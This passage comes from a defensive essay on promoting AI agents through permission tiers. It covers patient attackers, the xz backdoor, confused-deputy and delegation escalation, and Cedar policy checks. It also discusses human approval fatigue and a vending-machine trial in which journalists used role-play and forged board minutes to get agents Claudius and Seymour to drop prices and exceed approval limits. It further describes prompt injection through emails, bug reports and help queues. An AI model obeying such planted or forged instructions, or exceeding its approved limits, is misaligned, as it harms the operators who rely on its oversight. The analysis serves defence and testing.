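The cap and the longer record have almost the same effect on the attacker, but the cap also limits the damage if the attacker goes ahead, while the longer record requires more supervision of every honest agent. Suppose supervising an action costs the company $1 and 999 of its 1,000 agents are honest. Requiring 900 extra actions would then cost about $900,000 in supervision for the honest agents, to discourage one theft of $10,000. That is a poor use of money as a defence against patient agents, though it might still be worth doing to exclude careless ones.

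Charging for the record directly may be cheaper for honest operators. Kreps mentions a contract that makes Bob compensate Alice if he betrays her. A refundable deposit would work similarly if the company can discover the abuse before returning the money.

*Planted temptations* are fake opportunities for abuse. For example, the company could let an agent approve a $10,000 refund to an account the agent's operator controls, make it look as if nobody will check the refund, and block the payment if the agent approves it. This lets the company offer a very large prize without risking the money.

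Before promotion, a patient attacker can decline any temptation that might be a test. If good actions cost the attacker $1 each, 100 of them reduce the value of waiting from $10,000 to $9,900, so the attacker should take an apparent $10,000 only if it is more than 99% likely to be real. If good actions cost $50 each, waiting is worth $5,000 and a 50% chance is enough. Temptations are therefore more effective when a good record is expensive to build. Small temptations would catch impatient or badly behaved agents, but not an attacker waiting for a larger prize.

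After promotion, the attacker has no reason to keep waiting and must eventually act on some opportunity. If half of the opportunities are fake and look exactly like the real ones, the company has a 50% chance of catching the attacker on the first attempt. Testers should check that the fakes don't differ in some obvious way, such as always involving a new customer.

Even together, the three changes would deter the operator only if each good action cost at least 40 cents, and an AI agent might perform a trivial one for a cent. To remove the incentive to wait, the company has to bring the value of top-tier abuse close to what the operator can already take. If the cap were $200 and half the opportunities were fake, the expected prize would be $100, the same as the operator can take today, so having to pay anything for good actions would leave no reason to wait.

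### What slow promotion does achieve

The calculations above assume that the attacker can wait, but many can't. Someone using a stolen account expects the owner to notice, perhaps within days. If an attacker values a reward 5% less for each action they have to wait, $10,000 after 100 actions is worth about $59 to them now, so they would rather take $100 immediately.

The company then loses $100 instead of $10,000, and learns about the attacker while the agent has few permissions. In Kreps's example, most of the bad Bobs reveal themselves at less than a third of full scale. Slow promotion also forces an attacker whose agent gets banned to build a new record, provided the company can stop them from buying one. And it filters out agents that are merely unreliable, which might well be the larger problem for most companies. The problem arises when people treat a long record as evidence of good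 intentions and so remove the checks.

### A typo fix at PyTorch

GitHub, a site where people develop software together, has used a promotion rule since 2021. Anyone can propose a change to a public project by submitting a *pull request*. The project can then run automated jobs, called workflows, to test the proposed code. People exploited this by submitting pull requests that used the workflows to mine cryptocurrency at someone else's expense.

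In April 2021, GitHub (2021) began requiring a collaborator with write access to approve first-time contributors' workflows. An approval applied only to the current version of the pull request, so a contributor couldn't get a harmless version approved and then run a different one. GitHub also began penalising the account that submitted abusive code instead of the project's account. At first nobody could opt out of the approvals. In July, after feedback from project maintainers, GitHub (2021) added settings that gave them more control over when they had to approve workflows.

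The rule had two tiers, and one accepted contribution was enough to move from the first to the second. After one faultless action, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 95%, by the formula at the start of this section.

Still, this was a reasonable defence against cryptocurrency miners. They wanted a little free computing from many projects, and each promotion applied to only one project. Getting a contribution accepted in every project would probably have taken more effort than the computing was worth.

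The promotion was much more useful to an attacker in projects that ran workflows on their own machines (self-hosted runners). A stranger's code could take over such a machine and reach the passwords and access tokens on it. PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, had self-hosted runners attached to its public project.

In 2023, researchers submitted a typo correction to PyTorch. Its acceptance made them contributors, so their later pull requests could run workflows without anyone's approval (Willison, 2024). They used this access to obtain credentials and reported the problem. According to SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain Compromise*, attackers could have used the same weakness to put malicious code into PyTorch.

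GitHub itself had been vulnerable to a related attack. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) describes a misconfiguration that gave access to some of GitHub's internal infrastructure. Khan thought an attacker could very likely have used this access to tamper with the standard images from which GitHub's hosted machines start, which would have put every customer using those machines at risk. GitHub paid Khan a $20,000 reward for the report.

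The PyTorch researchers proposed requiring approval for all outside collaborators, whether or not they had contributed before. This removes the promotion altogether but gives maintainers more work. PyTorch chose other controls instead. Willison suggested that GitHub should make it more obvious when an approval also gives the contributor future access. That would address a separate weakness, which is that a maintainer who accepts a spelling correction may not realise they are also promoting someone.

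### GitHub's settings today

GitHub now offers three settings for public projects:

| Who needs approval | How someone escapes it |
|---|---|
| First-time contributors who are also new to GitHub | Have an older account, or get one change accepted |
| All first-time contributors (the default) | Get one change accepted |
| All external contributors | Become a member of the project or its organisation |

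GitHub's documentation now warns that, under the first two settings, a malicious user could qualify with a typo fix or another harmless change, even if it is included in someone else's pull request. The documentation says the approval settings are meant to limit unexpected use of computing resources on GitHub's machines, and it tells projects with self-hosted runners to take further precautions whichever setting they choose. Some workflows run in the trusted context of the main project regardless of the approval settings.

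GitHub has documented the weakness but kept the default. This may be defensible, as many projects use only GitHub's machines and would gain little from checking every returning contributor. But for a project with self-hosted runners, the default gives a stranger far too much access after one correction.

A more recent change relies less on a contributor's record. In July, GitHub (2026) began automatically holding workflow runs in public projects that it identified as potentially malicious. A collaborator with write access must then approve the run through an authenticated web session. GitHub introduced this after attackers used stolen credentials to submit malicious workflows. Someone who steals an account inherits its good record, so checking the workflow itself may catch attacks that a reputation rule would miss, depending on how well GitHub detects them.

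GitHub is also previewing rules that let administrators control who can trigger workflows, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. By default, anyone with write access can still trigger them. An "evaluate" mode shows administrators what a proposed rule would block before they enforce it.

### Two years of useful work on xz

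The PyTorch researchers needed to make only one small correction, whereas the person or group behind the xz backdoor worked for more than two years. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools, and many Linux systems include its library, liblzma. On several popular versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins also loaded this library, so anyone who controlled this small project could potentially get into a great many servers.

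According to CyberScoop, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first fix in October 2021. In March 2022, two other personas, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, began criticising the maintainer, Lasse Collin, for slow updates. They appeared to want Collin to bring in Jia Tan as a new maintainer. One of them asked why Jia Tan couldn't add the changes directly.

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes Jia Tan as a diligent and effective contributor before becoming a co-maintainer. The Intercept (2024) notes that this role allowed Jia Tan to add code without anyone's approval. Jia Tan then used the new access to install a carefully hidden backdoor.

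Andres Freund, a software developer, found the xz backdoor because remote logins on a test system were using too much processing power. Freund (2024) announced the discovery on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He explained that part of the malicious code was only in the packaged releases, so even a careful reader of the project's public source code would not have seen all of it.

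Jia Tan's record was mostly genuine, so a stricter score would probably have led to the same promotion. Stricter vouching might not have helped either, since Jia Tan had worked with the project's founder for years. Two checks would have made the attack harder without requiring anyone to guess Jia Tan's intentions: having a second person approve each change even after the promotion, and automatically comparing the public source with the packaged releases.

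The case also shows that an attacker can be patient when the prize is large. If the work took half the time of a programmer paid $100,000 a year, two years of it would cost $100,000. That is far too much for someone who wants to mine cryptocurrency, but it may be cheap for a government that wants access to servers around the world. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, so the real budget is unknown.

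### Records that AI agents can build

Building a record like Jia Tan's used to require a person's time. The security company Socket reported that an AI agent called Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in two weeks. Socket did not show that the agent was malicious, and it may just have been looking for useful work. But an attacker could build a reputation the same way, and a maintainer who looked only at the contributions would have trouble telling the difference.

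This matters most for rules that count actions. GitHub's default setting requires only one accepted change per project, so an agent that submits a hundred changes could earn promotions in several projects even if most maintainers ignore it. Requiring ten accepted changes would add work, but much less than it did when a person had to write each one.

An AI agent can't shorten a six-month minimum period, but an attacker can run many agents through it at once. If keeping an agent active costs $1 a day, 100 agents would cost about $18,000 over six months, or $180 each. After that, the attacker has 100 promoted agents to use. A minimum period therefore delays a new attacker more than it deters an established one. It works better with a limit shared by all of an operator's agents.

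## What a new permission makes possible

Even if a company promotes only honest and competent agents, the permissions it gives them can be dangerous in combination. What an agent can do with a new permission depends on the permissions it already has and on whose requests it follows.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could use its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive debugging notes. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own folder. That folder also contained the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

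The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler had no way to specify that it was writing the notes on the customer's authority and the statistics on its own authority. Hardy calls such a program a *confused deputy*. The compiler's code was correct until Tymshare added the permission. To notice this, Tymshare would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

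A new permission can make an AI agent a confused deputy, meaning that the agent uses its access on behalf of someone who lacks it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the HR database, but the agent does, because it needs the database for administrative work. If the agent answers, the employee gets salary data they couldn't have accessed themselves.

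Before a promotion, a team can list every resource that the agent will be able to reach but some of its users can't. Suppose an agent serves 40 employees, and a promotion gives it access to three folders that only 10 of those employees may open. The other 30 shouldn't be able to reach the folders through the agent, which makes 3 × 30 = 90 combinations of employee and folder, few enough to test each one with an actual request.

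Tymshare first let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each file, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers *capabilities*, references that identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give it one for the billing file only if the customer already had it. An AI agent could similarly be limited to the employee's own access when it handles the employee's requests.

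It seems safer for software outside the agent to enforce this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and that a malicious request may arrive inside a document or an email.

### Permissions that travel with a task

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which an agent that lacks the permission for an action asks an agent that has it to act instead, and the second agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction. In a variant, the first agent configures and launches a new agent to do what it is not allowed to do itself. Permission to launch agents can therefore give an agent indirect use of every permission the new agents can have.

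*DelegateGuard* (2026) traces such problems to "delegation without attenuation", where a subtask gets more authority than it needs and keeps it for too long. Suppose an agent has an access token that lets it read invoices and make payments. It asks a helper to add up last month's invoices and passes on the token. The helper can now make payments too, perhaps for as long as the token lasts. A token that only allowed reading invoices and expired after an hour would have been enough.

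*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* traces one such failure. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without saying that the user authorised only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can check who is calling but has no way to detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

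*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would require cryptographic evidence at every handover that traces each agent's authority back to a permission a human granted. If that evidence included the limits of the original permission, the payment service could detect that the user had never authorised a payment.

Helpers can also keep running after someone terminates the supervising agent that launched them. Reid and colleagues call these helpers orphaned instances. If helpers have their own credentials, demoting the supervisor may not affect them either. Testers can demote a supervisor mid-task and check what its helpers can still do.

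### Whether an agent can ever obtain a right

A list of current permissions isn't enough to rule out such attacks, because agents can use some permissions to acquire others. The *safety question* in access control is whether a given party could ever obtain a given right through any sequence of moves that the rules allow. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

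Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might access. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, one command checks that Sam owns a file and then gives Joe the right to read it.

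The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that moves along an endless tape and changes one symbol at a time according to fixed rules. Harrison and colleagues represent each square of the tape as a user in the table:

- The symbol on a square becomes an invented right that the user has over itself.
- Another invented right shows where the machine is and what state it is in.
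- "Own" rights link each square to the next.
- Each rule of the machine becomes a command that checks for the old symbol and state, deletes them and enters the new ones.
- If the machine runs past the last square, a command creates another user.

The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine eventually reaches that state. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary machine will reach its final state, so none can determine whether an arbitrary system will leak a right.

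Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrects two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects this theorem. It also questions the original definition of a leak, under which a right leaks if it enters a cell that didn't contain it a moment earlier. If an agent lost a T3 permission and later regained it, that would count as a leak. Tripunitara and Li think it makes more sense to ask whether a right can appear where it was absent at the start, and they show that this question is undecidable too.

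A company can still answer the safety question for its own tier scheme. Harrison and colleagues stress that their result doesn't rule out algorithms for particular systems. If a system can't create new users or files, an algorithm always exists, though it may be very slow. They also recommend leaving trusted parties out of the analysis, because if an administrator can grant the right to others, the answer is trivially yes. For a tier scheme, the team could leave out the staff who can edit the trust database, then add them back one at a time to see how much depends on each person.

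### Systems that are simple enough to check

The safety question is much easier in the *take-grant model*, which Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes and extends. An agent with a "take" right over another agent can copy any of that agent's rights. An agent with a "grant" right over another agent can give that agent any of its own rights. Agents can also give up rights and create any number of new objects, yet the time needed to answer the safety question grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

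The check is quick because it mostly involves looking for chains of take and grant rights. If the agents cooperate, rights can travel along such a chain in either direction, which designers may not expect. Suppose a T4 supervisor can take rights from a T1 agent, but the T1 agent has no rights over the supervisor. The T1 agent could still get permission to delete files:

1. The T1 agent creates a folder, with take and grant rights over it.
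2. The supervisor takes the grant right over the folder from the T1 agent.
3. The supervisor grants the folder its own right to delete files, perhaps by saving an access token there.
4. The T1 agent takes that right from the folder.

Every step obeys the rules. The supervisor has to cooperate, but a prompt injection might be enough to make it do so.

The model is too simple for many real systems. An agent with a grant right can pass on any right it has, so the model can't represent a rule like "may share read access but not delete access". Bishop also distinguishes transferring rights from transferring information. An agent that copies payroll data into a folder shared with suppliers leaks the data without giving anyone a new right, so a team has to check for such leaks separately.

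*Role reachability*, the question of whether someone could ever get into a particular role, is closer to a tier scheme. Many organisations give people permissions through roles, and let certain administrators add people to roles or remove them. *Toward Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, by Jha, Li and colleagues, uses the example of a bank where nobody may be both a cashier and a loan officer. Alice manages the list of employees, Andy the list of cashiers and Adam the list of loan officers.

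Carl, a cashier, can become a loan officer if Andy removes him from the cashier role, Alice makes him an ordinary employee and Adam makes him a loan officer. Bob, a loan officer, can't become a cashier unless Adam first removes him from his current role. If the bank trusts Adam not to do this, Bob can't become a cashier. The analysis therefore shows the bank whom it has to trust to prevent such role changes.

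Jha and colleagues found that role reachability is PSPACE-complete, as did Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*. The time needed to solve it therefore probably grows exponentially in the worst cases. Jha and colleagues also found two restricted versions that are quick to solve, one of which covers the scheme in Oracle's database software.

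*Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* (Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato) proves that if k roles allow their members to change other people's roles, an analysis never needs to follow more than k + 1 users at once, however many users the system has. Roughly, it needs at most one helper to fill each of these roles, plus the user trying to reach the goal. This holds even if ordinary users can become administrators.

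Suppose a company has 1,000 agents and four roles, and members of two of those roles can promote or demote others. The analysis has to follow only three agents at a time. Each agent could have any of 16 combinations of roles, so three agents have 16³ = 4,096 possible arrangements, compared with 16¹⁰⁰⁰ for all 1,000. For policies with thousands of users, Ferrara and colleagues often had to follow only three or four of them.

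These methods don't model scores, so the cautious approach is to assume that an agent can eventually earn any promotion that depends only on its score. The team can then ask what a T1 agent could get done before its first promotion.

### A four-tier example

Suppose a company has one agent in each of AWS's tiers, called A1 to A4. An agent that can't finish a task may hand it to the agent one tier above, which then uses its own permissions. The designers think this is safe because A1 can't contact A3 directly. Could A1 get a file modified, which requires T3?

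To find out, the team starts with A1 and repeatedly adds every agent that could receive the task next.

| Handovers | Agents that could have the task | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1 | Read and list |
| 1 | A1, A2 | Also write |
| 2 | A1, A2, A3 | Also execute and modify |
| 3 | A1, A2, A3, A4 | Full access |

The search is complete because no further handover adds anything. A1 can give the task to A2, which can give it to A3, which can modify the file. AWS requires human approval for high-risk actions at T2, but A2 only passes the task on, so there may be nothing to approve.

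AWS's lowest-tier rule blocks this path. For each state, the team now has to record who has the task and the lowest tier it has passed through. The possible states are (A1, 1), (A2, 1), (A3, 1) and (A4, 1). A3 can still receive the task, but the gateway treats it as a T1 agent and does not modify the file. Adding an agent to a chain can never raise the chain's lowest tier, so the rule works for any number of agents and handovers.

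Now suppose the company adds a help queue where agents of every tier can post requests. The queue stores the text of each request but not the tier of the agent that posted it. A1 posts its task and A3 picks it up. The gateway treats the task as having started with A3, so the new state is (A3, 3) and the modification goes ahead. The path now takes one handover, compared with two without the lowest-tier rule. A review of the queue's permissions would probably miss this, since the queue can't modify files.

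The gateway could treat every task without a recorded origin as T1. This would close the path through the queue and any similar paths. But it would also block A3 from modifying files as part of a legitimate scheduled job if the scheduler didn't record a tier. The company would have to fix every such tool before release. Testers can send a harmless request from a T1 agent through each tool that carries text between agents, then check which tier reaches the gateway.

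The rule also doesn't cover people outside the scheme. A stranger who emails A4 has no tier, so A4 is the only member of the chain.

### Comparing policies with Cedar

AWS's gateway uses Cedar, a language for writing access rules. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains that a single applicable "forbid" policy overrides any number of "permit" policies.

This makes the forbid policy on T1 agents a strong protection, but it can also hide mistakes. Suppose someone writes a permit meant to let agents delete temporary files, but forgets to limit it to those files. At T1 the mistake has no effect, because the forbid policy blocks all deletion. When the company promotes an agent to T2 and removes the forbid policy, the agent can delete anything.

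Testers might not notice this if they try only a few requests. The toolkit in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, from June 2025, considers every possible request instead. To check T2, the team would write a second set of policies, a ceiling that allows everything a T2 agent should be able to do and nothing more. The check then works like this:

1. The tool translates both sets of policies into logical formulas.
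2. It combines them into a formula that is true only if the real policies allow a request and the ceiling denies it.
3. A program called an SMT solver looks for values that make the combined formula true.
4. If the solver finds some, the tool can turn them into a specific example, such as A2 deleting the payroll archive. If the solver proves that there are none, the real policies allow nothing beyond the ceiling.

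The toolkit can report that a new set of policies is equivalent to another, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable (each allows something the other doesn't). Comparing T2 with T1 wouldn't reveal the mistake about temporary files, because T2 is supposed to be more permissive. T2 should be equivalent to the ceiling or less permissive than it.

AWS demonstrates the tool on a photo-sharing app. The original policy lets owners see all their own photos and lets other users see public ones. A developer splits it into three simpler policies, one of which forbids access to private photos. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, though the two look equivalent. The forbid policy also prevents owners from seeing their own private photos.

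The results are trustworthy for the policies themselves. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proved that five such analyses never miss a violation or report a false one, provided the solver works correctly. The analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications. A typical query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, so a company could easily run these checks whenever a policy changes.

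But a correct policy doesn't guarantee a secure system. Bishop calls an abstract model "safe" if nobody can obtain a right they shouldn't have, and a real system "secure" only if it correctly implements a safe model. A tool called "archive file" might copy a file and then delete the original. Cedar would receive only a request to archive, so the comparison could prove that no T2 agent may use the delete tool even if T2 agents were deleting files through the archive tool.

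The comparison also misses changes in the data that policies rely on. If a policy lets members of a "trusted" group modify files, adding an agent to the group gives the agent that power without changing the policy. If the help queue loses A1's tier, Cedar will use the wrong information even though the rule is right. Cedar also decides each request separately, so the comparison can't show that two permitted actions are harmful together.

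Testers can cover some of these gaps by running every tool on a copy of the system and recording which files, messages and payments each tool changes. They can then compare this record with what the policy's author thought the tool did.

### Copilot and hackerbot-claw

Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* describes a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, disclosed in August 2025. Copilot could change a settings file without the user's approval, and planted instructions could exploit this to run code on the user's computer. A reachability search could have caught the flaw if it had included the settings file among the things the agent could write to. An agent that can change the rules for its own permissions can give itself every permission those rules control. The same concern applies to Microsoft's governance toolkit, which by default lets its highest-scoring agents modify policies. A forbid policy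 covering files that control permissions at every tier, including T4, would be a sensible default.

In early 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent, attacked automated workflows in public projects. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes what happened at Datadog, which makes monitoring software. Between 27 February and 2 March, the account opened 16 pull requests and two issues, and posted eight comments, across nine projects at six organisations.

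One target was a Datadog project recently made public. Its workflow had permission to write to the project because it automatically updated certain files and labels. The workflow also didn't separate the names of contributed files from its own commands, so a contributor could influence what it ran. The attacker's first attempt failed. The second came 18 minutes later, and about two minutes after that the attacker had added a harmless change to a new branch. The workflow ran within seconds of a stranger's first pull request, whereas at PyTorch researchers first had to get a typo fix accepted.

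Datadog's detection system flagged the first pull request almost immediately, and the company fixed the workflow about 11 hours later. Meanwhile, organisation-wide rules limited the damage by preventing the workflow from changing the main branch or version tags, and from creating or approving pull requests. Like Cedar's forbid policies, these rules applied even though the workflow had write permission.

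The attacker also planted instructions in two bug reports, trying to get the AI system that sorts reports to relabel every open issue and edit the list of people responsible for the code. The model recognised the attempts and ignored them. Hamsen and colleagues found that even if it had obeyed, it couldn't have changed any code or reached sensitive secrets.

Comparing policies probably wouldn't have caught the vulnerable workflow, because the workflow needed its write permission. Looking for confused deputies could have caught it, because the workflow could write to the project and a stranger who couldn't controlled some of its input. The stranger's control over that input mattered much more once the project was public, so a team should repeat this check whenever new people can send input to an agent, even if nobody's permissions have changed.

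## Human approval, reports and demotion

Tier schemes rely on people to catch what the scoring and access rules miss. In the AWS design, a person approves an agent's high-risk actions at T2, and each refusal can lower the agent's safety measure. The approval step works only if the person notices bad proposals and judges good ones fairly.

### How often people say yes

The best published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

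If one in a thousand proposals is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of proposals, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

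Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Adding a human to the automated check would have caught 943, raising the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published this. The testers had no files of their own at stake, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful. The decline over a session may be partly a selection effect, because people who click through prompts quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

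Experienced users often turn off approval prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Some may have been changing a default they never liked. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues against rules that would require a human to approve every action.

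The shift seems reasonable for software, where people can test the result and often undo it. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Interrupting an agent also doesn't help if it has already deleted the only copy of an archive.

### Fewer and better prompts

If an agent proposes 1,000 actions, one of them dangerous, and asks for approval of each, the reviewer soon learns that careful reading almost never turns anything up. An automated filter can reduce the number of prompts. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the actions in a sample of ordinary internal use, and caught 83% of 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions. If a filter with those error rates sent the actions it flagged to a person, the reviewer would see about five prompts per 1,000 actions, and roughly one in six would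 be for a dangerous action.

The reviewer never sees the 17% of dangerous actions that the filter misses. Even so, a reviewer who catches only 5% of dangerous actions when asked about every action would do better with the filter if they caught more than 6% of the dangerous actions it flagged. A reviewer who would read all 1,000 proposals and catch 90% of the dangerous ones would do better without the filter. Anthropic makes a similar point about auto mode, calling it arguably a regression for people who approve every action carefully.

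People seem to read approval requests when the question deserves some thought. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that users don't accept plans automatically. A file agent could likewise ask once about a plan to delete forty old archives instead of asking forty times, though the plan should list them in a way that makes an unusual item easy to spot.

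What the reviewer sees also matters. Auto mode's check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Human reviewers usually do see them. *Human-agent trust exploitation*, a training lesson from the security vendor Snyk, recommends giving reviewers one-click access to the underlying evidence and recording how long they spent and whether they opened it. Without that record, a careful approval and one given without review leave identical log entries.

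Inattentive approval also distorts the AWS score. If reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous proposals, an agent whose reviewed proposals were all dangerous would have a safety cap of 86.4. With full marks elsewhere, it would score 97.3, enough to enter T4. Reviewers would surely notice an agent that bad, and the other safety checks should reduce its score. But if one proposal in ten were dangerous, refusals would lower the agent's score by only about 0.3 points.

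A team can repeat Anthropic's experiment on its own reviewers before release, placing some of the planted proposals late in a long session. Even a small trial is useful. If 4 of 30 reviewers catch the planted proposal, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 31%, and 31% would still be too low for the company to depend on approval for anything irreversible.

### The vending machine and the forged board minutes

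An approver can also fail by believing the wrong person is in charge. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a three-week trial in which Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs let journalists test an AI agent named Claudius. Claudius started with $1,000, ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the workplace chat service Slack.

While only a handful of people were in the chat, Claudius was strict and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then nearly 70 journalists gained access. One of them, Katherine Long, convinced Claudius over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour giveaway. Another journalist cited an invented company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also acquired a PlayStation, even though a person was supposed to approve its purchases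 at this stage.

The next version used a newer model and added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Long responded with a PDF in which she described the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun. She also wrote minutes of an imaginary meeting at which the board suspended Seymour's approval powers and halted all for-profit sales.

Both agents reacted well at first. Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated, and Seymour demanded that one of four named people confirm the meeting. But after discussing it further with Claudius, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals and rules as the conversation got longer. The model also had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic's customers use.

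Seymour had also been a weak check in Anthropic's own offices. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. In a separate incident, Claudius believed an unsupported claim about how a group of employees had voted and announced that one of them was now the actual chief executive.

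Today's models are probably harder to fool, but a better model wouldn't fix the way this system handled authority. Before release, testers should have checked whether a message alone could remove the supervisor's powers. If it can, a convincing enough forgery may eventually work. It would be safer to store those powers in a setting that only a logged-in administrator can change, and to keep prices unchanged until the administrator acts. The second version limited individual orders to $80, but that didn't stop the agents from giving away stock they already had.

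The test also needed to run for a long time, because both versions resisted at first and would have passed if a tester had tried each trick only once. Testers should work in groups, vouch for each other's false claims and keep going for as long as real users could. They should judge the agents by whether the machine still charges for snacks rather than by what the agents say, since Seymour's first response sounded excellent.

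### Refusals as a weapon

A reviewer may also refuse good proposals on purpose, perhaps because they expect the agent to take over their job or want a rival team's agent to fail. Older reputation systems have had similar problems, such as retaliatory feedback on eBay and hostile raters suppressing accurate Community Notes.

Under the AWS cap on the safety measure, a reviewer who refuses more than one action in five keeps even a flawless agent out of T4. An ordinary good agent is more vulnerable:

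| Average on the other four measures | Refusals that block entry to T4 | Refusals that push an agent out of T4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | More than 20% | More than 45% |
| 98 | More than 12% | More than 37% |
| 96 | More than 4% | More than 29% |

These percentages may be based on very few decisions. If people review only five of an agent's proposals in the relevant period, two rejections produce a rejection rate of 40%.

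Under the scoring formula alone, a flawless agent would still reach T3 even if reviewers refused every proposal. The safety floor might keep it out if AWS applies the floor to the capped measure. In that case, with a floor of 60, a reviewer could demote an agent by refusing more than 40% of its proposals. Raising the floor to 80 would keep out more unsafe agents, but it would also let a hostile reviewer demote a good agent by refusing just over 20%.

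Dropping the cap would be a mistake, since refusals are one of the few parts of the score that the agent doesn't influence directly. A company could limit how much any one reviewer affects the refusal rate, and send a sample of refused proposals to a second person who isn't told the first decision. It should be wary of penalising reviewers simply for refusing a lot, because they would learn to approve everything, as they do with approval fatigue.

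To test whether unfair refusals can get an agent demoted before anyone notices, one reviewer can secretly refuse a share of good proposals, starting at 5% and rising to 50%. The team records when the agent loses standing and when somebody notices the refusals. If the agent is demoted long before anyone questions them, the cap needs a second check.

### Getting someone else's agent demoted

An outsider can't refuse an agent's proposals but may be able to get it demoted through AWS's injection check. For example, a customer could include a known injection phrase in a complaint, which a refund agent then copies into its case notes. The agent would lose its tier even though it ignored the planted instruction.

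The agent needs at least 50 good actions to regain its tier, so a sender could, with almost no effort, keep it demoted permanently by filing one such complaint every 50 actions.

Harmless text will sometimes cause the same problem without any attacker. If a demotion trigger had the same 0.4% false-alarm rate as auto mode's check, an agent would have an 18% chance of at least one false demotion in 50 actions, and a 70% chance in the 297 actions that the slowest reading of the AWS rule requires for T4.

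According to Anthropic, auto mode scans web pages and files for planted instructions and adds a warning to suspicious text before the agent reads it. If the agent then tries something dangerous, a check blocks the action and prompts the agent to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the session ends if nobody is available. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry only once.

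That may be too gentle for an agent with access to payments. If planted text really has taken control of a T4 agent, every minute of delay gives the attacker more time. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss if the company does nothing about a real one, and D the cost of restricting an innocent agent. Restricting the agent is worthwhile when

p > D ÷ (D + L)

If L is $10,000 and an hour's suspension costs $200, the company should suspend the agent even if only 2% of alarms are real. A ten-day demotion that costs $5,000 is justified only if at least 33% are real. Both figures assume that the response prevents the whole loss. It therefore makes sense to suspend dangerous permissions immediately on weak evidence, but to change the agent's tier only after someone has checked whether it obeyed the text.

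An attacker could still cause repeated suspensions. The company should be able to trace the text to its sender and restrict that account, much as GitHub began penalising the accounts behind abusive pull requests instead of the projects they targeted.

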